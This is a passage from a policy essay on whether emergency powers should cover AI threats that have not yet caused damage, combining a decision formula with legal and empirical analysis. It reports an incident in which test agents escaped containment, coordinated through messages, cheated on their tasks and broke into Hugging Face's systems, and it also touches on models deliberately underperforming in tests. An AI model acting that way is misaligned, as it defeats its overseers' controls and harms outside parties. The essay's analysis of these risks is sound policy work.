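A simple calculation shows what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *H* the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and *C* the damage done by using the emergency power, including lost business and lost freedom. Acting now would avert a share *r0* of the harm, and acting later a smaller share, *r1*. Assume that waiting reveals whether the threat is real.

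If the government acts now, it pays *C* whether or not the threat is real. If the threat is real, the government also suffers the harm it could not avert. Its expected loss is:

C + p(1 − r0)H

If the government waits and the threat turns out to be false, it loses nothing. If the threat is real, it uses the power late and suffers more of the harm. Its expected loss is:

p[C + (1 − r1)H]

Acting now is better when the loss from acting is smaller than the loss from waiting, which simplifies to:

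(1 − p)C < p(r0 − r1)H

The left side is the expected cost of a false alarm. The right side is the extra harm that the government should expect from delay. Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which early action is worthwhile:

p > C / [C + (r0 − r1)H]

In the table, *H* is 1,000 and *r0* is 0.9, so the disaster is a thousand times as bad as the least harmful use of the power, and prompt action would prevent 90 percent of the harm. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real AI threat.

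| Cost of using the power (C) | Share of harm averted after waiting (r1) | Probability above which acting now is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 9.1% |
| 21, including expected abuse | 0.5 | 5% |
| 21, including expected abuse | 0.89 | 68% |

If using an emergency power would do little harm and delay would do a lot, a government should act on a threat that has only a 0.3 percent chance of being real. If acting later would work almost as well, it should wait unless the chance is above about 9 percent. The disaster is equally bad in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much the government loses by waiting.

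Expected abuse can matter just as much. If, for example, the government has a 2 percent chance of abusing the power in a way that does as much harm as the disaster itself, the cost rises from 1 to 21 and the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 5 percent. People who agree about the danger from AI may therefore disagree about declaring an emergency because they trust the government to different degrees.

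The calculation assumes that waiting settles the question. If waiting reveals nothing, the government gains nothing from delay, and its choice is between acting now and not acting at all. Acting is then better whenever *p* is above *C*/(*r0H*), which is about 0.11 percent with the cheap power and 2.3 percent once the cost includes expected abuse. Tests usually reveal part of the truth, so the threshold would lie between these figures and the ones in the table.

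The calculation also assumes that using the emergency power would do no more damage later than it would now. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It describes measures against AI systems that have escaped control, ranging from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and even electricity supplies, and the most severe of these would themselves do catastrophic damage. If waiting made action a hundred times as damaging, the 9.1 percent threshold in the table would fall to about 0.9 percent, even though late action would still avert 89 percent of the harm from the threat.

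### When nobody knows the probability

Nobody can measure *p* for a disaster that has never happened, and expert estimates may differ widely. But a government only needs to know whether *p* is above the threshold. If credible estimates run from 1 to 20 percent and the threshold is 0.25 percent, every estimate supports early action. If the threshold is 5 percent, whether to act early depends on which estimate the government accepts.

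However, the harm is often as uncertain as the probability, so anyone can lower the threshold by imagining a worse disaster. If *H* is a million instead of a thousand, the threshold in the table's first row falls to about one in 400,000. No forecaster can tell a probability that small from zero. A government that accepted such arguments would soon be declaring emergencies over every frightening scenario with some expert support, and nearly all of those emergencies would be false alarms.

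One response is to require some minimum evidence, such as a dangerous result that independent testers have reproduced, before anyone calculates the risk. The International Court of Justice did something similar when it required Hungary to establish that a peril existed. The drawback is that a real danger might not produce such evidence until it is too late.

Governments can also change the other quantities without agreeing on *p*. An emergency power that expires after two weeks and doesn't allow censorship has a lower *C*, so mistakes do less harm. A rehearsed way to shut down a model within an hour raises *r1*, which makes waiting safer.

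The formula also clarifies the three meanings of imminence. A court that demands near certainty considers *p* but ignores how much would be lost by waiting. A government that argues this is its last chance to act considers the gap between *r0* and *r1* and may ignore both *p* and *C*. Closeness in time is a rough guide to *p* and to that gap, since people usually predict next week better than the next decade, and a near danger leaves fewer opportunities to act. It is a poor guide when a danger is far off but must be prevented soon.

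### A forecast, a test result and a theft

Superintelligence is a speculative and unrealised threat, and the danger may be distant. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. Given that range, a disaster from superintelligence is neither clearly close nor nearly certain, so it would fail the test that Hungary failed.

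Only the last-chance meaning gives much support to emergency action based on the forecast. Gruetzemacher distinguishes escapes after which regaining control would be extremely costly from escapes after which it would be impossible. If control could not be regained after a superintelligent system escaped, *r1* would be zero, and governments would have to act before anyone built such a system.

However, the claim that people could never regain control is itself mostly theoretical, so the weak evidence affects the calculation twice, through both *p* and *r1*. No one would know when the last chance had come. It might be the next large training run or one ten years away. An emergency that had to last until the danger passed would also be far more burdensome than the brief measure in the table.

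A dangerous test result is better evidence than a forecast but, as with the replica grid, it does not make an attack near certain. It may also overstate or understate the model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice because real tasks are messier. If a model recognises the test and deliberately performs below its ability, the result would understate the danger.

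The danger is close in time only if another event is about to happen, such as the developer publishing the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot be recalled and have safeguards that are easier to remove. If the developer plans to publish on Friday, Thursday is the last chance to keep the model contained. Officials can check this last-chance claim much more easily than the one about superintelligence, because they can read the release schedule.

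Thieves who steal a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Even if the theft is certain, an attack may not follow, since the thieves might want to sell the model, study it or use it to write software. But an attack might come within hours, so the danger could be imminent in the European Court's sense even if nobody knows the thieves' plans.

A government may have very little time to recover stolen model weights. While the weights are on a single server, police might seize it, and acting early would avert much more harm than acting late. Once the thieves have sent copies abroad, both *r0* and *r1* may be close to zero for any measure aimed at the model, and the government would probably do better to protect likely targets, such as hospitals and grid operators.

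### The Hugging Face incident

A real case in July 2026 tested some of these distinctions. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced the agents' safeguards so that the results would show their full abilities. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

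OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving messages for one another and had reached the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took an affected system offline, then resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

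Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Agents then targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products.

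Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set, so they looked for a way to cheat. The researchers think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

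Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from theirs, though they wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. Because they had so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they said those agents were often unreliable. Their explanation of the motive is therefore less certain than the basic facts of the break-in, which OpenAI also reported.

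The agents had broken into another company, so this threat was not speculative. As far as these reports show, it was a precursor incident, without deaths or serious disruption. The danger was close and certain while the attack was under way, but an emergency power would have been hard to use against it. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, so before then officials would probably not have known which company to order to stop.

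After OpenAI contained the agents, the relevant danger was another escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. OpenAI expected many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Another incident was therefore plausible, perhaps soon, but a disastrous one was far from certain.

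OpenAI called July's incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it "might be the last one we get". In terms of the formula, that is a prediction that *r1* will soon fall, because people may not be able to stop the next group of agents in time. Whether it is right depends on what the next escape would look like, and July's events give some support to both sides. OpenAI stopped the agents soon after it understood what they were doing, which suggests that late action can work, but the attack on Hugging Face was already over by then.

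## Arguments for keeping unrealised AI threats out of the definition

Someone can expect the next escape to be far worse than July's and still not want a government to declare an emergency before it happens. The usual reasons are more about how governments behave once they hold exceptional powers than about AI. Lawyers and economists developed most of these arguments while writing about terrorism, tariffs and epidemics, and some apply to AI better than others.

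### Nothing definite to verify

Legislators who vote on an emergency, and judges who review it, need facts they can establish for themselves. When the emergency rests on a forecast of harm from AI, they can only choose which experts to believe.

Ackerman (2004) makes a well-known version of this argument in *The Emergency Constitution*, an essay responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted governments to be able to detain terrorist suspects briefly without the usual evidence, in return for strict limits on how emergencies begin and continue. He rejected letting a government declare an emergency over a "clear and present danger". Security services report threats to presidents and prime ministers every day and have no incentive to play them down, so a leader could nearly always cite a frightening report. The report would also be secret, so nobody outside the government could assess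 it. Ackerman thought it pointless to make the leader prove the danger in court, because the situation would have changed by the time the judges finished. He preferred to require an actual attack, which he called "an indisputable reality, beyond the capacity of politicians to manipulate".

Ackerman had another reason, based on the purpose of emergency powers. Constitutions traditionally grant them so that the state can survive an invasion or a coup. He argued that terrorists might kill hundreds of thousands of people but cannot replace the government. After an attack, the government mainly needs to show frightened citizens that it is back in control and working to stop a second strike. If no attack has happened, there is less panic to calm, and he expected ordinary methods to be enough. His proposed clause therefore applies only after a terrorist attack that kills large numbers of civilians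 and threatens to recur. Some people suggested a fixed minimum, such as a thousand deaths, but he preferred to leave the number to political judgement.

The point about panic does not apply well to AI. People who want early action are trying to prevent the first disaster, whereas Ackerman's design is meant to prevent a second attack after the first has happened. That is reasonable if the country can recover, and he was confident that the American government would survive even a nuclear bomb in a major city. But he did not extend this reasoning to threats to the state's existence, which he wrote need separate rules and might plausibly call for sweeping powers. A superintelligent system that nobody could control would presumably be such a threat, so Ackerman's position does not clearly support requiring an actual attack for every AI danger.

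His point about secrecy applies better to AI, though the evidence often comes from companies instead of spies. A company might exaggerate a danger to make its product seem powerful, or play it down to protect a release. Outsiders can at least repeat a test on a model, which they can't do with an informant's report. A precursor incident also leaves records, and investigators could identify the 41 Hugging Face servers on which OpenAI's agents had run code.

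Damage may be less "indisputable" when AI is involved, because its cause may take days to establish even when the effect, such as a power cut, is obvious. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. A dishonest government could blame an ordinary equipment failure on an AI system, and nobody might be able to disprove it for a while.

### No natural end

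People tolerate emergency powers because they expect them to be temporary. Floods and wars end, but nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI model, and developers cannot recall a model they have published. If the existence of a dangerous capability counts as an emergency, the emergency could last as long as the technology does.

American experience gives some reason to worry that emergencies will persist. Nixon (2025), in *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, counted 51 national emergencies in effect in March 2025, the oldest declared in 1979 over Iran. She writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against government overreach, but she also cites government lawyers, who told the Supreme Court that Congress had presumably known for decades that a time without any national emergency was unlikely. In Israel, according to Temple University's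 *Permanent Emergency*, renewing the state of emergency has become routine, and the government uses emergency mechanisms mainly for matters unrelated to national security.

However, requiring active damage before an AI emergency can be declared would do nothing to end the emergency afterwards. The US emergency over Iran began with a hostage crisis and Israel's with a war, and both have lasted for decades. An emergency declared after a deadly AI attack could last as long, because copies of the model responsible might still be running on thousands of computers.

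Ackerman's solution is to make an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks at most if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. A further two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the next 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. If the first approval lasted two months, the 80 percent rule would apply after about six months, and 21 of the 100 US senators could then end the emergency by voting against an extension.

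Ackerman expected the rising majorities to change behaviour well before the final vote. A president who knows that he will soon need his opponents' support has a reason to use his powers sparingly. Legislators who voted for the emergency in the first weeks can later vote against it without looking weak. To make sure legislators know what they are voting on, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would have a year to report. He would also ban censorship throughout. If an emergency lapsed, the government could not restart it at once with a bare majority, because the required vote would fall only gradually.

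South Africa has a simple version of this system, in which the National Assembly can approve the first extension of an emergency by a simple majority but needs 60 percent for later ones. Ackerman welcomed this but noted that the ruling party then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to extend an emergency indefinitely without other parties' votes. He did not insist on the numbers in his own proposal, writing in a shorter version for The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details".

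An escalator would end an AI emergency when political agreement ran out, which might be well before the danger passed. Repeated terrorist attacks could keep legislators voting for extensions, but with an AI threat that has caused no damage, they would have no similar events to remind them of the danger. A company that wanted the emergency to end would have to persuade only a fifth of the legislature. However, six months would often be long enough for a parliament to write an ordinary law, and the emergency could end when that law took effect.

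### Time to forecast, time to legislate

A government may not need emergency powers if parliament can legislate in time. Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's work on liberty and national security, described emergencies in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) as "sudden, unexpected crises that require immediate action". She argues that presidents need emergency powers because existing law may not cover an unexpected event, and Congress, which has to debate legislation in two chambers, cannot always respond quickly enough. In her view, these powers should last only until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to act.

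A danger that experts predict two years ahead is neither sudden nor unexpected, and Congress has time to act. A government that can describe the danger well enough to declare an emergency can usually draft a bill to address it. Goitein counts only five national emergencies before 2019 that did not rely on IEEPA, the sanctions law. All five followed sudden events, such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Donald Trump broke the pattern in 2019 when he declared an emergency to fund his border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. He said then that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build the wall faster.

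People who favour early action can reply that legislatures are too slow for AI. Evidence about AI can become outdated within months, and many statutes take longer than that to pass. A danger that people expect can also arrive suddenly. Californians know that a large earthquake will come, but they will have little or no warning when it does.

This reply is strongest when a legislature cannot act in time, for example in the hours after thieves steal a model, and weaker when the legislature has had months and has chosen to do nothing. John Yoo, who helped expand presidential powers as an official under George W. Bush, made this distinction in an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *The 911 presidency*. He said presidents use emergency powers "to step into a political gap because Congress chooses not to act". If Congress considers a ban on superintelligence and decides against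 it, a president who imposes one by declaring an emergency overrules the legislature, even if his fears are sincere.

Legislatures can also act quickly. France's parliament created a state of health emergency in March 2020, in the first weeks of the country's epidemic. But people were already dying, so the example partly supports those who fear that legislators will move quickly on AI only after it has done serious damage.

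### Broad triggers and abuse

Governments sometimes declare emergencies because they want the powers that come with them. A broader definition of an emergency gives them more opportunities to do this, and one that includes threats that have not yet caused damage lets them do it before any disaster has happened.

Bjørnskov and Voigt, the economists who compared the world's emergency clauses, have also studied, with Khesali, how governments use them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022) examined 853 declarations and identified 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to violate their constitutions. In a summary on the website of IFN, a Swedish research institute, Bjørnskov and colleagues also reported that among 97 emergencies declared over domestic events, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution allowed emergencies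 on more grounds. This finding directly supports a narrow definition, but it rests on a small sample, and the journal abstract does not mention it.

In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) again found more unlawful behaviour under permissive emergency clauses during the pandemic, but this time unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely in countries with a better rule of law. This is surprising, though violations may be easier to detect in countries with strong courts and a free press.

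*Emergencies* (2022), the two economists' study of natural disasters, is useful because governments can't invent such disasters. It gives each constitution one score for how easily the government can declare an emergency and another for how much power the government then gains. The first score combines who may declare the emergency, who must agree and which grounds count. The data cover up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, in years when a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. The study uses regression to estimate how the two scores were related to deaths, accounting for the number of people affected, national income, the form of government and other factors.

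More people died in disasters in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency powers, especially the power to suspend rights. When disasters were severe, those governments also violated people's physical safety more, for example through torture or political imprisonment. The overall score for how easily a government could declare an emergency had no statistically significant relationship with deaths. When the study examined the score's components separately, a broad list of grounds for declaring an emergency was associated with more deaths, but only in earthquakes and other geophysical disasters. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against giving governments broad emergency powers than against letting them declare emergencies on broad grounds.

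The economists write that where an emergency is particularly easy to declare, 15 percent of the people affected by disasters such as earthquakes and floods die. This estimate is hard to believe, because few floods kill anything like that share. Their model uses logarithms, so the figure may instead describe how steeply deaths rise with the size of the disaster. The results were also much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency, so the emergency clauses may not have caused the deaths. Countries with generous clauses may be badly governed in other ways that the model did not capture.

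Bjørnskov and Voigt found a similar pattern in their work on terrorism. In *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world* (2021), they studied 48 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation from 1970 to 2014. Governments declared emergencies more often where doing so was politically easier, and they were more likely to increase repression after terrorist attacks where the constitution gave them more discretion. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that repression generally rose substantially after a declaration.

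A narrow definition might lead governments to abuse other powers instead. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *This Time is Different?*, found that many governments treated executive decrees as a substitute for a state of emergency in the first wave of COVID-19. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, there is no strong indication that constitutional safeguards limit abuse at all. Mexico has declared an emergency only once under its 1917 constitution, in 1942, but other countries have been under almost permanent emergencies despite their safeguards.

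None of these studies covers an emergency over AI. More importantly, the economists' index counts the kinds of danger that a constitution accepts as grounds for an emergency, but doesn't measure how close the danger must be. It therefore cannot show whether governments abuse their powers more when the law lets them act before any damage occurs. Emergency measures on AI would also fall mainly on large companies, which have more resources to defend themselves in court than protesters or journalists do.

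Evidence from the United States is more recent but mostly concerns one president. The Associated Press found that 30 of the first 150 executive orders of Trump's second term cited an emergency power or authority. According to ABC News, he had invoked IEEPA 21 times, as often as Barack Obama in his entire first term, which began during a financial crisis. The White House replied that Trump was rightly using these powers to fix problems he had inherited. The count does not separate abuse from routine use, and presidents have long relied on IEEPA for ordinary sanctions. Goitein compares Trump's nine declarations of national emergency in eight months with Joe Biden's 11 in four years. In her view, Trump made almost all of his to get around Congress.

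This record gives Americans reason to distrust broad emergency powers. But adding AI forecasts to the definition of a national emergency would change little in the United States, because the National Emergencies Act does not define the term. The argument would matter more in a country such as India, where Parliament deliberately narrowed the grounds for declaring an emergency.

An AI crisis might also strengthen a president more than earlier crises did. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Rozenshtein (2025) argues that emergencies used to be limited because they were rare and eventually ended, but that AI creates a permanent threat by giving attackers an advantage over defenders. He imagines a foreign power using AI to attack the electricity grid or the banks. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency powers, and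 the government starts monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis might pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next emergency. Rozenshtein expects little resistance because the president would act before Congress could, secrecy would hide the details, and judges usually defer on national security. The president's own AI systems might also help decide what counts as an emergency.

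He gave the lecture before the 2026 rulings on tariffs and the Campbell power plant, in which judges were less deferential, although neither case involved an attack. His example also begins with real damage, so excluding unrealised threats would not prevent the expansion he fears.

Rozenshtein also warns that competition with China could become a permanent emergency that justifies deploying AI faster. This warning does apply to unrealised threats. One president could use a broad trigger to stop a dangerous model, as its supporters tend to imagine, but a later one could use it to override safety rules on the ground that falling behind is the greater danger.

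### Crying wolf

The Cato Institute replied to Sanders that calling AI a national emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real AI emergency came later. Cato accepts that one might come, perhaps as a widespread cyberattack, and mentions earlier work by its own Kevin Frazier on limiting the government's powers in such a case. As Cato acknowledges, Sanders had only given a speech. A formal declaration that proved unnecessary would probably damage the government's credibility more than a speech, because it would have burdened people.

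Cato offers no evidence that earlier alarms have made people ignore later dangers. It lists past technology fears, including those about the Y2K computer bug and the 2019 release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that now seems basic. These examples show at most that people have worried too much before. Y2K may not even show that, because programmers spent years repairing systems before the deadline, and successful repairs can make a real danger look like a false alarm.

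Judges have grown more sceptical of emergency powers, according to Elena Chachko, which is some evidence of a similar effect. But they were reacting to how presidents had used those powers, not to a sincere warning that turned out to be wrong. Nixon makes a comparable claim about the public, writing that Americans who learn that a "national emergency" has led to a tariff will conclude that the words have lost their meaning. This is plausible, but she cites no survey or experiment.

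The damage to credibility would also depend on how the government behaved. A government that said in advance which test results would end the emergency, and then ended it when those results came in, could lose much less trust than one that kept renewing it. Waiting can also reduce trust if people learn after a disaster that officials had good evidence and said nothing.

### Excluding forecasts or excluding everything before damage

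These arguments could support two rules. The milder one excludes speculative threats, so a government could not declare an emergency based on a forecast alone. The stricter one excludes every threat that is not yet causing damage, even if police have found a stolen model with a tested plan to attack the grid at midnight and believe other copies are running elsewhere.

The arguments about verification and time to legislate support the milder rule but not the stricter one, because police could show the plan to a judge and no parliament could pass a law before midnight. The lack of a natural end is a reason to limit the length of any AI emergency, including one that begins with a deadly attack, so it favours neither rule.

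The danger of abuse is the best argument for the stricter rule. If a government may act before any damage occurs, somebody has to judge the evidence, and a dishonest government can misjudge it on purpose. Ackerman recognised that requiring an actual attack removes much of that discretion. The midnight plot is not a complete answer to him, because a law that lets an honest government act on strong evidence also lets a dishonest one claim to have it. Acting before damage also risks false alarms, which could make people take later warnings less seriously. This worry supports the stricter rule too, but it has little evidence behind it and becomes weaker as the evidence for the threat improves.

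Under the stricter rule, the government must face the first attack with only its ordinary powers. Ackerman was willing to accept this for terrorism because he believed the country would recover. His essay gives much less support for waiting if the country might not recover from the first AI disaster.

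## Arguments for letting the definition cover unrealised AI threats

Supporters of a wider definition begin with the case that Ackerman's essay leaves open, a disaster from which the country does not recover. They argue that some AI disasters would be too fast to stop or impossible to undo, so a government could prevent them only by using exceptional powers before any damage occurred. If so, requiring active damage would make those powers unavailable in the cases where they matter most.

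### Speed and irreversibility

Fast harm and irreversible harm are different. An attack on a bank's computers might take only minutes but cause damage that engineers can repair in a week. A published AI model might do no harm for a year, but nobody can recall it.

The best real evidence on how fast AI threats can move is the break-in at Hugging Face, where AI agents acted faster than people worked out what was happening. But OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, so the delay in recognising the problem was as much to blame as the agents' speed.

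The evidence that a loss of control would be fast is much weaker. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three imagined emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. In the first, a company lets an AI system do much of its research, and within "a few days to a few months" the system far surpasses the best human scientists. The government has about 48 hours after the first warning signs to halt development, secure the model's weights and assemble experts. These figures are assumptions in a scenario that the paper offers as an illustration, not a forecast.

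The evidence on irreversibility is better, at least for the spread of a model. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Deletion is also hard to prove, and Barnett calls verifying it an unsolved problem. Developers normally keep many copies on different chips during training and save others as they go, and an employee or intruder may have taken one before any inspector arrived.

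A model could spread irreversibly without doing irreversible harm. For example, people might use it mainly for fraud, while companies repair the weaknesses it exploits. Barnett accepts that even a system able to copy itself from server to server and resist shutdown might be incapable of large-scale harm. If such a system were dangerous, however, the remedies would be drastic. He cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even these might not work.

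The supporters' argument applies only to disasters that are both fast and irreversible. If the harm is fast but repairable, the country can recover and declare an emergency afterwards, as Ackerman proposed. If it is irreversible but slow, parliament has time to legislate. The best-documented event that is both fast and irreversible is the publication of a model's weights. Publication is not damage in itself, so a government that had to wait for damage could never use an emergency power to prevent publication. This is a good reason to let a trigger cover the imminent release of a model with proven dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to cover forecasts about models that nobody has built.

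Emergency powers can be hard to reverse too. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), an article on how constitutional states should respond to violent crises, describes how judges later apply emergency rulings to ordinary cases and how new institutions remain after the crisis that produced them. The American executive kept much of the power it gained during the Great Depression and the Second World War. A later parliament can repeal a bad law, so this risk is not equal to that of extinction, which nobody can reverse. But a government that acts early to prevent extinction may still make a permanent mistake.

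### Barnett's closing window

A government might lose the ability to intervene long before any disaster. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain further frontier AI development if they came to see it as unacceptably risky.

Barnett first describes in detail what restraint would involve. Governments would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the ban easier to evade. Each country would let others verify its compliance. Barnett then identifies 15 developments, which he calls pathways, that would make this arrangement much harder or impossible to run, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

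| Group | Pathways | Barnett's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't track existing chips or new production, or others defeat the monitoring | Both tracking failures difficult to reverse; defeated monitoring reversible |
| Training limits | Training spread across many small clusters, more efficient algorithms, new kinds of AI, failed limits on research | Algorithms and new kinds of AI almost impossible to reverse; the other two difficult |
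| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself | All three almost impossible to reverse |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, enforcement is weak, alliances shift | Dependence and shifting alliances difficult to reverse; the other three reversible |

AI chips are fairly easy to locate at present, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Smuggling and ordinary exports are spreading them more widely, and a state that expected a ban might stockpile them. Even a small share of the world's chips, if untracked, might be enough for a large secret training run.

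Better algorithms cause a different problem, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the slowest rate, ten of the same chips could train it in the same time after a little over six years, and at the fastest, after less than two. If the trend continued until someone could train such a model on a single consumer graphics card, a limit on computing power would be useless.

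Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If somebody released a dangerous model, governments would therefore have to watch small clusters everywhere instead of a limited number of large ones. The pathways can also make one another worse. For example, a model that could do AI research by itself would undermine any rule aimed at human researchers.

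Barnett's method is conceptual, and the ratings are his own judgements. He gives no probability or date for the window closing. The results also depend on the strict arrangement he assumes. He acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring would matter less to governments content with legal liability and company reporting. A development that made a worldwide training ban unworkable might still leave a government able to order one company to switch off one model.

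Barnett also admits that there are no clear "points of no return". Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, because a clear signal may come too late. But the lack of a clear signal is a serious problem for anyone drafting an emergency law, because the law's trigger has to state a condition that a legislature or court can check, and "shortly before it is too late" is not one. The last-chance test in the law of self-defence has the same weakness.

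Barnett recommends using built-in location devices to track chips, limiting direct sales to small buyers, controlling exports of chip-making equipment, and funding research on monitoring. He also wants company reports of dangerous capabilities and incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and talks between the United States and China. These measures would not halt AI development, and he expects them to cost relatively little. He does not ask for emergency powers, and legislatures could adopt most of the measures as ordinary law.

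Ordinary law also suits the slower pathways better. Chips spread and algorithms improve over years. A government could not stop either with an order that lapsed after 30 days, and no country could stop them alone. The release of a dangerous model is the main exception, because it could happen on a particular day and a government with authority over the developer could prevent it.

### The analogy with imminent war

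India's president may proclaim an emergency before a war begins, and Germany's parliament may declare a state of defence when an armed attack is imminent, so both constitutions already cover unrealised threats. Supporters of a wider definition argue that if an AI danger is as grave and as close as an imminent war, there is no good reason for a constitution to cover only the war.

Opponents can answer that a threatened invasion is easier to verify than a forecast AI threat. Other governments can see troops gathering at a border in satellite photographs. Moving an army is expensive, so doing it is some evidence that the other side means to use it. When the troops go home, everyone can see that the danger has fallen. With AI, qualified people disagree over whether the danger exists at all, and nothing visible would show that it had passed.

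This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. An army on exercise can look much like one preparing to invade, and governments can be badly wrong about conventional enemies, as some were about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Some evidence about AI is also quite solid, such as the stolen model on the gang's server.

A fair comparison pairs AI threats with military threats supported by similar evidence. A forecast that AI agents will be able to shut down power grids in two years is like a prediction that a neighbouring country will one day become hostile. A model that has shut down a replica grid is more like a foreign army that exists but has not moved. The Indian and German clauses on imminent war would not apply to either military example, and German commentators did not think decades of Soviet strength were enough to justify even the lesser state of tension. The stolen model with a tested plan to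 attack at midnight resembles the army at the border. Treating AI threats like war would therefore cover the stolen model, but not the forecast or the replica grid test.

The analogy better supports widening the range of causes that can justify an emergency. Under India's clause, an AI system that nobody controls would not qualify as a cause, even minutes before it blacked out a city. Uncertainty about the threat is a poor defence of that result, because the evidence might be excellent.

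A country could treat war, rebellion and AI consistently either by allowing early action against all three or by requiring each to have begun before the government can use emergency powers. The drafters of the 1987 Philippine constitution thought early action against rebellion was too dangerous and removed the power to take it. Someone who agrees with them could choose the second option.

Governments have interpreted imminence loosely before. In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus describes how the British government, when it detained foreign terrorist suspects after 2001, assumed that the threat was permanent and that a threat need not be imminent to justify emergency measures. A tribunal reviewed the detentions and the law expired unless Parliament renewed it, but Dyzenhaus still thought that the detainees were in a "legal black hole". A government might likewise describe AI as a danger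 that is always present, and the comparison with an army about to attack would then no longer support using emergency powers.

### Leaders who will act anyway

Suppose a president sincerely believes that an AI system is about to escape and kill many people, but the law does not recognise this as an emergency. Supporters of a wider definition expect him to act anyway, either by stretching a law meant for something else or by breaking the law. They would rather give him a proper power with time limits and judicial review.

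Presidents have stretched emergency laws, as Biden did with the hacking emergency and Trump did with his tariffs, but neither case shows what a leader would do if he feared an imminent catastrophe. In both cases the president stretched a law that was already broad, so a broader definition might only give presidents more room to do the same.

Gross also expects leaders to act, but thinks lawmakers should respond in the opposite way. He argues that constitutional limits have rarely restrained governments in violent crises, and that the measures governments adopt in those crises tend to become part of ordinary law. If lawmakers widen emergency powers to allow such measures, he argues, they permanently weaken the law. He also considers it naive or hypocritical to insist that officials will always obey the ordinary rules.

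He proposes an "extra-legal measures model", in which the prohibition stays in place. An official who believes that only breaking it can save the nation may do so, but she must openly admit it. The public then decides how to respond. The legislature might pass an act protecting her from prosecution, or voters might re-elect her. Otherwise she could lose her office, face criminal charges or have to pay compensation. Because she can't know how the public will respond, she has a strong reason not to break the law unless she is convinced that she must.

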